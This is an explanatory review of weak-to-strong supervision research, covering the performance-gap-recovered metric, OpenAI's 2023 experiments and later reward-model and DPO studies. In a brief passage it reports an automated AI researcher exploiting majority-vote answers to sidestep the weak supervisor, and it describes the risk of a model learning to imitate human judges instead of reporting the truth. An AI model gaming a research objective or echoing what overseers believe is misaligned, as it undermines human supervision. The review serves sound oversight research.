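# Extending weak-to-strong supervision to reward modeling, reasoning and vision

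## The weak-to-strong experiment and how it is scored

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a large AI model on answers from a smaller, less capable one and measure how much better the large model performs than the small one. A team at OpenAI introduced the experiment in December 2023. The small model stands in for humans, and the large model for AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. Other researchers have since applied the idea to models that score chat responses, to mathematical reasoning and to image recognition.

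Developers train chat assistants largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate responses and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) motivated the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by pointing out that RLHF works well only while the raters can tell good behavior from bad. Their example of a case where it would fail was an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which nobody could reliably rate for safety or for whether it does what the user wanted. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), says humans would be "weak supervisors" relative to such a system.

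Code on that scale now exists. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) described how Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust in 11 days, adding more than a million lines. Sumner's confidence in the result came mainly from an existing test suite with a million checks and from reviews by other instances of Claude. Tests can check a translation because the old program already defines what the new one should do, but plenty of other work has no such tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of safety research implies. On those tasks, human approval is not good evidence that an answer is correct, and training on approval favors the errors that people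 miss. Nobody can directly measure how well a training method carries over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. A stand-in experiment is useful because the researchers have the right answers, even though the supervisor in the experiment does not.

### The procedure

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on examples of one task. All the models in the original language experiments were already pretrained, and the experiment consists of fine-tuning them in different ways.

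Suppose a dataset holds thousands of science questions paired with proposed answers, with each pair accurately labeled as correct or incorrect. Burns and colleagues split datasets like this in half, keeping pairs that share a question in the same half. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on one half using the true labels. Its accuracy on a separate test set is the weak score. The weak supervisor then labeled the other half. Because it had not trained on those pairs, it could not repeat memorized labels, so its labels contained the mistakes that a model of its ability makes.

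Next they fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on this second half, using the small model's labels instead of the correct ones. On the language tasks these weak labels were probabilities (for example, a 0.7 chance that the answer is right), so they included some of the supervisor's uncertainty as well as its answers. Training on all the weak labels without trying to correct for their errors is called naive fine-tuning. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test score is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of how well the large model can do the task with good supervision.

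*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains what each part of the experiment represents. The small model, trained on correct labels, represents a human with the right values but limited ability. The large model represents an AI system that is powerful but not yet aligned with those values, and the task represents whatever human value or skill people want the system to learn.

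The small model's training, the ceiling and the final test may use correct labels, but the student's training must not. This is hard to guarantee, because a researcher who tries many training methods and keeps the one with the best test score is using correct labels to choose. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they had checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods, and as a safeguard they held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks. They also called it "cheating" to use correct labels to decide when to stop training, since a real supervisor of a superhuman system would have no such labels.

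### Performance gap recovered

The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5, which means the student closed half the gap. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. A student that gets 55% scores −0.25.

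Later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adopted both the procedure and the formula. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also used them, with nine copies of Claude searching for training methods that would raise PGR.

PGR is a ratio, so its interpretation depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student scores 70%, PGR is 0.5 with a ceiling of 80% but 0.33 with a ceiling of 90%. With a ceiling of 62%, the student needs to score only 61% for a PGR of 0.5, which on a 500-item test is five more correct answers than the supervisor. When the supervisor's score equals the ceiling, the formula divides by zero, and later tests found less obvious cases in which PGR means little.

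The ceiling score also depends on how well the ceiling model is trained, and a poorly trained one makes every student look better. When Burns and colleagues gave their students extra training on the text of chat responses, they gave the ceiling model the same training because it raised that model's score too. Comparing PGRs across papers assumes that the ceiling models were trained with similar care.

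### Why a student might surpass its supervisor

A large model trained on a weaker model's labels might not copy all the mistakes in them, because it has already learned a lot before this training. Burns and colleagues argued that if the model can write complicated code, it should already have some internal representation of whether a piece of code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels then only need to indicate which of the things the model has learned is wanted, and labels with a fair number of errors may be enough for that. This is called elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has rather than teaching it something new.

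Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of the idea for a simplified network. They assume that pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature to a small set of candidates without identifying which one it is, and they show that training on a weak model's outputs then identifies it with comparatively few examples. Their accuracy guarantee is limited by the supervisor's own error, so the theorem supports the claim that weak labels can elicit existing knowledge better than it supports the claim that the student outperforms its supervisor.

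A student can also score well because the supervisor taught it something new, not only because training elicited what it already knew. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student with 60% accuracy that trains on the labels of a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. It explores complementary knowledge as the explanation, meaning that the two models are right about different items and the student adds what the supervisor had learned to what it already knew. By contrast, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no outside labels and reports results that match or exceed those of human supervision on a variety of tasks. If a model can do that well without a supervisor, a high student score alone is weak evidence that the supervisor's labels helped.

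There is reason to expect no gain, because naive fine-tuning rewards the student for predicting what the supervisor would say. Burns and colleagues noted that, with unlimited data, it should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Paul Christiano and colleagues had described the same danger in theory in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes their distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Training on human labels rewards both equally where the human is right and favors the simulator where the human is wrong.

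PGR alone does not show how many of the supervisor's errors the student has copied. If a supervisor again scores 60% and a student 70% on a yes-or-no test of 100 items, the student may have corrected 10 of the supervisor's 40 errors and changed nothing else, so the two agree on 90 items. Or it may have corrected 20 errors and missed 10 items that the supervisor got right, so they agree on 70. The PGR is the same in both cases, but the first student repeats 30 of the supervisor's errors and the second repeats 20. A student that copied no errors could agree with this supervisor on at most 60 items. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, and after naive fine-tuning they often found it noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means that their students were copying some of the supervisor's errors even while surpassing it.

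### Fixed answers and generated answers

Most of the original tests were fixed-answer tasks, in which the model picks from a few given labels. Burns and colleagues converted 22 language datasets into yes-or-no form. They split each multiple-choice question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and balanced the items so that guessing would score 50%.

Reward modeling is also scored as a choice between two options, although the responses are free-form text. In RLHF, people compare two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher numerical score, and the assistant is then trained to produce responses with high scores. In the OpenAI setup, the predicted probability that a person prefers response B to response A is σ(score of B − score of A), where σ is a function that maps any number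 to the range from 0 to 1. A one-point lead for B gives a probability of about 0.73. The researchers left out the step in which the assistant is trained on these scores, and measured only how often the reward model picked the response that people had preferred.

Chess was the one generative task, in which the model had to write out the best next move given the moves of a game so far. It was a simple one, since the answer is a few characters long and each puzzle has one correct move. Worked solutions to mathematics problems are much harder to judge, because many different solutions can be correct and a wrong step can still lead to the right final number. The weak label is also a whole page of reasoning, which may be sound in some places and faulty in others. A student trained on it learns the supervisor's style and habits along with its conclusions.

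Methods that work on the language tasks do not necessarily work on other tasks. The most successful technique on the language tasks was a confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions where they differ from the weak labels. The 2023 version relied on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", and its inventors considered it practical only for tasks with few possible labels.

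A study's domain does not reliably indicate which type of task it used. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's 2026 project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report results for mathematics and coding, but their models judged whether a given solution was correct rather than writing one. Awano and Suzuki note that in some recent work the strong model generates the responses, which it did not do in the original experiment.

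### Two weaknesses in the comparison with human oversight

Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiment differs from the problem it represents. Both are likely to make the results look better than they should.

One difference between the experiment and the future problem is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human writing. Today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting small models' mistakes. In the 2023 experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did. This helps the scores, but it may happen only because the supervisor is a small model. To test what happens when copying is easy, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from around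 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss. The test is deliberately artificial, but it shows how much the headline results depend on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

More recent evidence points the same way, though less directly. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods that use either no labels or only labels from an easier task. One of their datasets consists of political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, which are unrelated. When the goal was to identify accuracy, most methods picked out political leaning instead, because it was the more prominent feature in the model. Methods could pick out what a human would believe for the same reason, and standard test datasets seldom contain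 a feature prominent enough to compete with the truth.

The other weakness is pretraining leakage. The large models were pretrained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably included, in some form, simple science questions with answers and chess games by fairly strong players. A weak supervisor may find it easy to elicit an ability that people demonstrate many times in the student's pretraining data. No such text would demonstrate a superhuman ability, and if a model acquired one in some other way, it might be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues tried once to remove the leakage, using image models pretrained without category labels, and the students still surpassed their supervisor.

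They also asked for follow-up work on "complicated generative tasks", and much of the later literature takes this up. A PGR of 0.5 on worked mathematics solutions is not necessarily the same finding as a PGR of 0.5 on yes-or-no science questions. The student's answers may have been checked against the correct ones, or the score may owe nothing to the supervisor. Wen and colleagues found one of their automated researchers exploiting the fact that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem is often right, which makes a weak supervisor unnecessary. The supervisor's errors may also be of a kind that no student would copy. For each new domain, one therefore has to ask what must stay the same as in 2023 for the result to count as the same finding, and whether enough did stay the same for the small model to remain a useful stand-in for human supervisors.

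## The 2023 comparison of language tests, chess puzzles and reward models

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment in three settings: yes-or-no language tests, chess puzzles, and the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. Larger students closed more of the gap on the language tests but less of it in chess, and in reward modeling almost no student closed much of it. The team tried several remedies, and each helped mainly in one setting.

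### Models, data and training

All the models came from one family and shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. GPT-4 was the largest, and its pretraining used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest model's. The family does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in this study is a small model from the GPT-4 family with roughly GPT-2's ability. The wide range of sizes let the researchers hold the supervisor fixed and see how results changed as the student got larger.

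The 22 language datasets include tests of ethics, commonsense reasoning, the sentiment of a text and whether one statement follows from another. For these tests, the researchers replaced the model's final layer, which normally produces the next word, with a layer that has one output for each of the two possible labels, so the student chooses a label instead of writing text.

Chess was the only generative task, so the student had to write a move instead of picking from a set of options. The puzzles came from the website Lichess. The researchers trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, then trained the student on the supervisor's often incorrect labels for another 50,000. They tested on 5,000 more. Some puzzles need a sequence of moves, but the test covered only the first.

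In reward modeling, the ground truth is the preferences of the people who compared the responses. A student that beats its supervisor is therefore better than the small model at predicting those preferences, but not necessarily better than the people at judging responses.

| | Language tests | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student produces | A yes-or-no label | The best next move | A score for each of two responses |
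| Form of the weak label | A probability | One move | A probability |
| Passes over the training data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| When training stops | When agreement with held-out weak labels is best | At the end | At the end |

The settings therefore differ in more than the task. The main comparison also uses GPT-4 as the student for language and chess but a GPT-3.5-level student for reward modeling. The training details may account for some of the differences in PGR between settings.

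### Results of naive fine-tuning

On the language tests, students recovered more than 20% of the gap (a PGR above 0.2) even when a very weak supervisor labeled data for a very large student. For the largest students, PGR was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is more encouraging for human oversight because it suggests that supervision can still work when the student is much more capable than the supervisor. These figures are medians, and results varied widely between datasets. On a few datasets, larger models did worse even with correct labels.

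The basic language result held up outside OpenAI. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 informative datasets. On four others, every model was close to perfect, so there was no gap to recover.

On chess puzzles, PGR was above 40% for some small gaps between supervisor and student, and close to zero for the smallest supervisors. With the supervisor held fixed, PGR fell as the student grew, because accuracy with correct training data kept rising substantially while accuracy with weak supervision leveled off. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

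In reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when student and supervisor were close in size. The absolute differences were also small. In the version Burns and colleagues published at a 2024 conference, the chart of reward-model accuracy runs only from about 60% to 72%, including the ceiling. If a supervisor picks the preferred response 62% of the time and the ceiling is 70%, a PGR of 10% puts the student at 62.8%, or eight more correct choices per thousand than the supervisor.

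The study did not establish why reward modeling went so badly. Burns and colleagues suggested that a pretrained model may not prominently represent which chat response people would prefer, which would make that knowledge hard to elicit with noisy labels. Disagreement among the people who made the comparisons probably also keeps the ceiling low, but that alone would not explain why students recover so little of the remaining gap. The difficulty also appears with models and data from outside OpenAI. Wen and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on public chat comparisons, and their best PGR was 0.23.

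### Overfitting to the supervisor's errors

Part of the shortfall comes from students learning their supervisor's mistakes during training. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes examples it sees many times, so it does well on the training data and badly on new data. The reward models saw each comparison only once, which makes such memorization unlikely. They still overfitted by becoming better at predicting the supervisor's labels for comparisons in general, including the ones it gets wrong.

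The researchers checked the student against ground truth throughout training. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy usually rose until the end. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of a single pass over the data. Training seems to first bring out what the student can already do and then teach it the supervisor's errors.

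If so, stopping early should help. Burns and colleagues measured how much by using the correct labels to pick the best stopping point, which they called cheating. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling. On the language tests, it gave 15 points more than training to the end, and 10 points more than the legitimate alternative of stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels is highest. These gains are slightly inflated, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck. They still show that agreement with the weak labels is a poor guide to when to stop, as one would expect if the student keeps getting better at predicting the supervisor after it starts getting worse at the task.

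In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in mathematics and dealt with it by filtering the weak labels instead of stopping early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified network with plenty of data, the student reaches a point early in training where it fits all the correctly labeled examples and generalizes better than its supervisor.

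### The confidence loss on language tests

The confidence loss, the most successful remedy on the language tests, blends each weak label with the student's own current answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x))

Here x is a test item, f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes", and w(x) is the weak label. The term h(x) is f(x) rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

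The two penalties are equivalent to one penalty with a blended target, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · h(x). Suppose the weak label w(x) is 0.4, a slight lean toward "no", and the student's rounded answer h(x) is 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.85. The confidence loss therefore trains the student toward a fairly confident "yes" instead of the 0.4 that naive fine-tuning would use.

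At that weight, the supervisor cannot reverse the student's answer on any item. Even a weak label of 0 gives a target of 0.75 if the student's rounded answer is "yes". The supervisor influences the student most at the start, because α rises steadily from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. In effect, the weak labels first point the student toward the task, and the student then trains increasingly on its own answers.

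A student trained on its own answers could end up confidently answering "yes" to everything if it happened to lean toward "yes" at the start. The researchers guarded against this by moving the rounding cutoff so that exactly half the items in each batch counted as "yes". In a batch of 32, the 16 items with the highest probabilities became 1 and the other 16 became 0. This works because the datasets contain equal numbers of each label. With unequal numbers, one could estimate the right share of "yes" labels from the supervisor's predictions. Chess moves and written solutions have no such share to estimate. The balancing step made little difference on most datasets but a large difference on a few.

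With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students also repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors, and in a handful of cases they agreed with the correct labels more often than with their supervisor. The method did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students and sometimes lowered accuracy when the two models were close in size. Even an 80% PGR leaves a noticeable shortfall in performance. In OpenAI's summary for general readers, Burns and colleagues put the resulting GPT-4 student between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

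Independent evidence for the confidence loss is weaker than for the basic language result. In EleutherAI's replication, it beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but a test of the average improvement gave p = 0.135, so the advantage could easily be chance. This does not contradict the 2023 result, because OpenAI also saw little effect in the size range that EleutherAI's two models correspond to. The large gain at the widest gaps between weak and strong models has been shown only in OpenAI's own models.

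The confidence loss produced a large gain on the language tests but not in reward modeling, where Burns and colleagues wrote that it "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later reported a slight improvement on data about which responses are harmless, using small models from the GPT-2 series and a smaller weight of 0.2.

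Another experiment supports the idea that the students in the language tests encoded more correct answers than they output. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the correct labels. On pretrained models without fine-tuning, the probe averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When the researchers first fine-tuned a model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the correct labels easier to recover from the activations, and the probe was clearly more accurate than naively fine-tuned students. The method is not usable as it stands because the probe needs correct labels.

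### Bootstrapping in chess

On chess puzzles, student models did well when the gap between them and their supervisors was small and badly when it was large, so the researchers tried crossing a large gap in several small steps. The smallest model labeled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labeled a new set of puzzles for an even larger one. This idea, called bootstrapping, has long been part of proposals for aligning very capable AI systems. People would align a system slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align a more capable one.

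A hypothetical example shows how training through intermediate models can help. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and three increasingly large models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly with a PGR of 5%, the student solves 23%. If each model instead trains the next larger one, and each step recovers 30% of the gap to the new model's ceiling, the students solve 26%, then 36%, then 49%. The gap between the supervisor and the next model's ceiling still widens, from 20 points to 34 to 44, because each student falls short of its ceiling and passes its errors on.

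Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models, with 50,000 fresh puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously leveled off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language and not at all in reward modeling. This makes sense given the naive results, since PGR did not fall in those two settings as the gap widened, so small steps had no advantage. Bootstrapping is therefore promising for human oversight only where people can supervise a slightly stronger system well, and the reward modeling results include no example of that.

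The team also tried to remove bad labels by keeping only the 5% to 20% about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped on both language and chess when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

Filtering the supervisor's labels more accurately makes a large difference. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) returned to chess puzzles with open models. They filtered the labels with a small network trained to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each label was correct. With a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, 95% of the chess labels that passed the filter were correct. Across chess, mathematics and general knowledge, students trained on the filtered labels did nearly as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. The filter also made bootstrapping work again, with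 gains accumulating as each student became the next supervisor.

This doesn't straightforwardly solve the 2023 problem, for two reasons. First, the chess filter was trained on puzzles with known answers, drawn from the same source as the puzzles it then filtered, so correct answers helped to choose the student's training data. Second, Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR is measured from the supervisor's. The untrained students scored zero in chess, so if a supervisor solves 40% of puzzles, the trained student 45% and the ceiling model 50%, recovery is 90% but PGR is 50%.

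Filtering may have another limit, because a weak supervisor's correct labels tend to be for easy items. Burns and colleagues tested the effect of training only on easy items, using correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. Lichess rates each puzzle by how difficult people find it, and the researchers used only puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. The models improved on average and often did better on puzzles rated up to 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Every label was correct, so the lack of progress on hard puzzles came from the choice of training puzzles, not from label errors.

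### Extra training on text for reward models

For reward modeling, the researchers tried to make the relevant features more prominent in the student before giving it any weak labels. In a step they called generative fine-tuning, they trained the student to predict the text of every response in the preference data's conversations, ignoring which response people had preferred. They had reason to think this might help, because earlier work had shown that a model trained to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive, even without labels.

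Generative fine-tuning raised PGR for reward models by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, from about 10% to roughly 20% to 30%, measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training. This is arguably the fairer figure to compare with practice, because developers normally start a reward model from a model already trained on examples of good assistant behavior. When the researchers also used ground-truth labels to choose the best point to stop training, PGR reached about 30% to 40%. That is comparable to naive results in the other two settings, but part of the gain depends on those labels.

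The student may also have improved because some responses in the extra text came from people or stronger models and were better than its supervisor could produce. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested collecting responses only from weaker models. The text did not directly reveal which responses people preferred, because it also included the ones they ranked worst. It remains unclear how much of the gain came from better examples and how much from making existing features more prominent.

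No single method worked everywhere. The team also tried stronger regularization (penalties that discourage large changes to a model), averaging a model's weights over the course of training, and having the student rephrase the questions, but none of these produced a significant improvement. The methods that did help depended on the setting. The confidence loss needed a small set of labels, bootstrapping needed good supervision across small gaps, and generative fine-tuning needed a feature that extra text could make more prominent. Because results varied so much across tasks and model sizes, EleutherAI concluded that even if a student does generalize in the desired way, someone has to verify that it did. This takes a more reliable source of correct answers than the weak supervision itself.

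### Reward models without reinforcement learning

The reward modeling experiment did not train an assistant on the reward models' scores, so it did not test the outcome that matters for a chat assistant. Burns and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a reward model with a high PGR would remain reliable when an assistant is trained to maximize its scores.

Reward models with the same accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons can have different effects when used for reinforcement learning. For example, two models might each pick the preferred response 68% of the time, but one makes scattered errors while the other consistently gives high scores to long, confident answers, whether or not they are right. Training an assistant with the second model would push it toward long, confident answers, while the first has no such consistent error to exploit. Consistent errors are a particular concern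 with weak supervision, because a model that overfits to its supervisor learns the patterns in the supervisor's mistakes.

The low PGRs are therefore evidence that weak labels elicit preferences poorly, but only indirect evidence about how a finished assistant would behave. In the 2023 version of the study, Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. In the 2024 version, they wrote that it "may scale poorly", which better fits an experiment without reinforcement learning.

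## Reward models trained on a weaker model's preferences

Several later studies trained assistants on a weak model's preferences, which OpenAI had not done. Some found these assistants about as good as ones trained on human preferences. This is surprising because weakly supervised reward models had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap.

### The loss on a weak preference

The probability that people prefer response A to response B is again σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probability.

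In a weak-to-strong experiment the label can be the supervisor's own probability, called a soft preference. Suppose the weak supervisor gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so its soft preference q for A is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the student gives A a probability of p, its cross-entropy loss is

L = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

with natural logarithms. A student that is 88% sure of A (a score difference of 2) has a loss of about 0.75. A student that copies the supervisor's 69% has a loss of about 0.62, the lowest possible for this label. The confident student does worse even if A really is the better response. Each training step moves the student's score difference in proportion to q − p, so here it shrinks the student's lead for A until the two models agree.

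On any single pair, the loss is lowest when the student matches the supervisor's probability, including its uncertainty. The student can only improve on the supervisor where it fails to imitate it exactly. Suppose A is the better response in ten pairs that the student cannot tell apart in any relevant way, and the supervisor gives A a probability of 0.8 in seven of them and 0.3 in the other three. The student minimizes its loss by predicting the average, 0.65, every time. It then picks the better response in all ten pairs, while the supervisor gets three wrong. But if the three errors share a detectable feature, such as the better response being unusually short, the student can lower its loss further by learning to make the same errors.

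Most of the follow-up studies use hard labels instead, which record only which response the supervisor scored higher. The student's loss then keeps falling as its confidence in that response rises. But a wrong label that the supervisor gave with 51% confidence counts as much as a correct one it gave with 99% confidence.

Some work on reward models uses "weak supervision" in a different sense, to mean labels from hand-written rules about features such as length, readability and offensive words. One example is *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024).

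### Assistants trained on a small model's choices

Most of the studies that go on to train an assistant use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score of a response with

β · log(probability under the assistant / probability under a reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the assistant from before this stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of good responses. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to the reference model.

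Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, applied DPO to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments about which of two chat responses is more helpful and harmless. They trained a 125-million-parameter OPT language model on part of the human-labeled data and used it to label the rest. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on these weak labels and another copy on the human labels for the same pairs. A third-party reward model built on Mistral-7B scored both models' responses to new prompts. The average score was 4.84 with weak labels and 4.63 with human labels, compared with about 2.2 before any fine-tuning.

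The weak labels' small lead over the human labels is probably noise. Over five random splits of the data, the weak labels averaged 4.81 and the human labels 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. Weak labels also did at least as well as human ones for several larger students and for summaries of Reddit posts. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, the weakly supervised assistants won about half the time. These results support the claim that the weak labels were as useful as the human ones, but not that they were better.

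The weak labels agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To see why the disagreement did so little harm, Tao and Li trained separate students on the pairs where the labels agreed and the pairs where they disagreed. As a control, they flipped human labels at random.

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only weak labels that agree with humans | 100% | 4.78 |
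| Only weak labels that disagree with humans | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human labels with 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only the unflipped labels from that control | 100% | 4.57 |
| Only the flipped labels from that control | 0% | 1.53 |

Random errors did far more damage than the weak model's errors, probably because most of the weak model's disagreements with people were over responses of similar quality. When they disagreed, the response the weak model chose scored only 0.36 points lower on average than the one people chose, and in 44.3% of cases it scored higher. When they agreed, the chosen response scored 2.27 points higher than the other. Some of the disagreements may well be mistakes by the human raters.

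It is still odd that labels contradicting every human judgment raised the score by 1.79 points, when the full set of weak labels raised it by 2.61. The response text may explain part of the gain. Anthropic's much larger models wrote the responses in HH-RLHF and OPT-125M only chose between them, so its student went through SFT on responses that OPT-125M could not have written. The same worry applied to OpenAI's extra training on response text. But the text cannot explain the whole gain, because the student trained only on randomly flipped labels ended up below its starting score.

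The supervisor's size hardly mattered, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. Supervisors with 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters produced assistants about as good as OPT-125M's, and labels from GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on the task, sometimes produced worse assistants. If a supervisor 64 times larger makes no visible difference, the test is not very sensitive to label quality, and a tie between weak and human labels is much less surprising.

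### Weighting preferences by the supervisor's confidence

If a weak supervisor errs mostly on close pairs, it should help to give those pairs less influence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply the student's loss on each pair by

C = 2 · (σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response) − 0.5)

where the scores come from the weak supervisor. C is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. The pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 gets a weight of 0.38.

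The soft-preference loss equals C times the hard-label loss, plus (1 − C) times a term that pulls the student toward 50%. Confidence weighting keeps only the first part. In the earlier example, the student that is 88% sure of A now has a loss of 0.05, and the one that copies the supervisor's 69% has a loss of 0.14. The method therefore doesn't discourage a student from being more confident than its supervisor when both favor the same response. It doesn't protect the student when the supervisor is confidently wrong.

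Afzali and colleagues trained small supervisors on 30% of the labeled pairs in three datasets. People supplied the original labels in two of them, HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 supplied them in the third. The researchers measured the quality of the finished assistant by having an existing reward model compare its responses with those of the same assistant before preference training. A score of 50% therefore means no improvement. With DPO, the averages over the three datasets were:

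| Supervisor and student | Original labels | Weak labels, Tao and Li's method | Weak labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M → OPT-13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

The gains were larger with two variants of DPO, and on average GPT-4 also favored the weighted method when it acted as judge.

The last two columns differ in more than the weighting, because the new supervisors learned to score responses directly with the Bradley–Terry loss, whereas Tao and Li's learned through DPO. Another experiment isolates the effect of confidence better by keeping only the 30% of pairs on which the supervisor was most confident. This raised the average score from 66.7% to 70.0% for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student, and from 60.8% to 66.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Since both students did better with fewer labels, the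 supervisor's confidence carries useful information.

The claim that weighted weak labels beat human labels is less well supported. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student on HH-RLHF, weighted weak labels scored 69.9%, which falls between the two scores reported for human labels in different comparisons, 71.5% and 64.4%. The human-labeled pairs also all had equal weight. A fairer test would apply the same confidence weights to the human labels, to separate the effect of the weak model's choices from the effect of emphasizing clear-cut pairs.

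Afzali and colleagues give further reason to doubt that these tests measure label quality well. When they reproduced Tao and Li's method on HH-RLHF, the OPT-125M supervisor agreed with people on 52.1% of pairs, while a supervisor of the same size trained with the Bradley–Terry loss agreed on 63.8%. Yet the 13-billion-parameter student trained with Tao and Li's method scored 56.7%, almost the same as the 56.9% it scored with human labels. If the test depended much on getting preferences right, labels that agree with people barely more often than chance should not have matched human labels.

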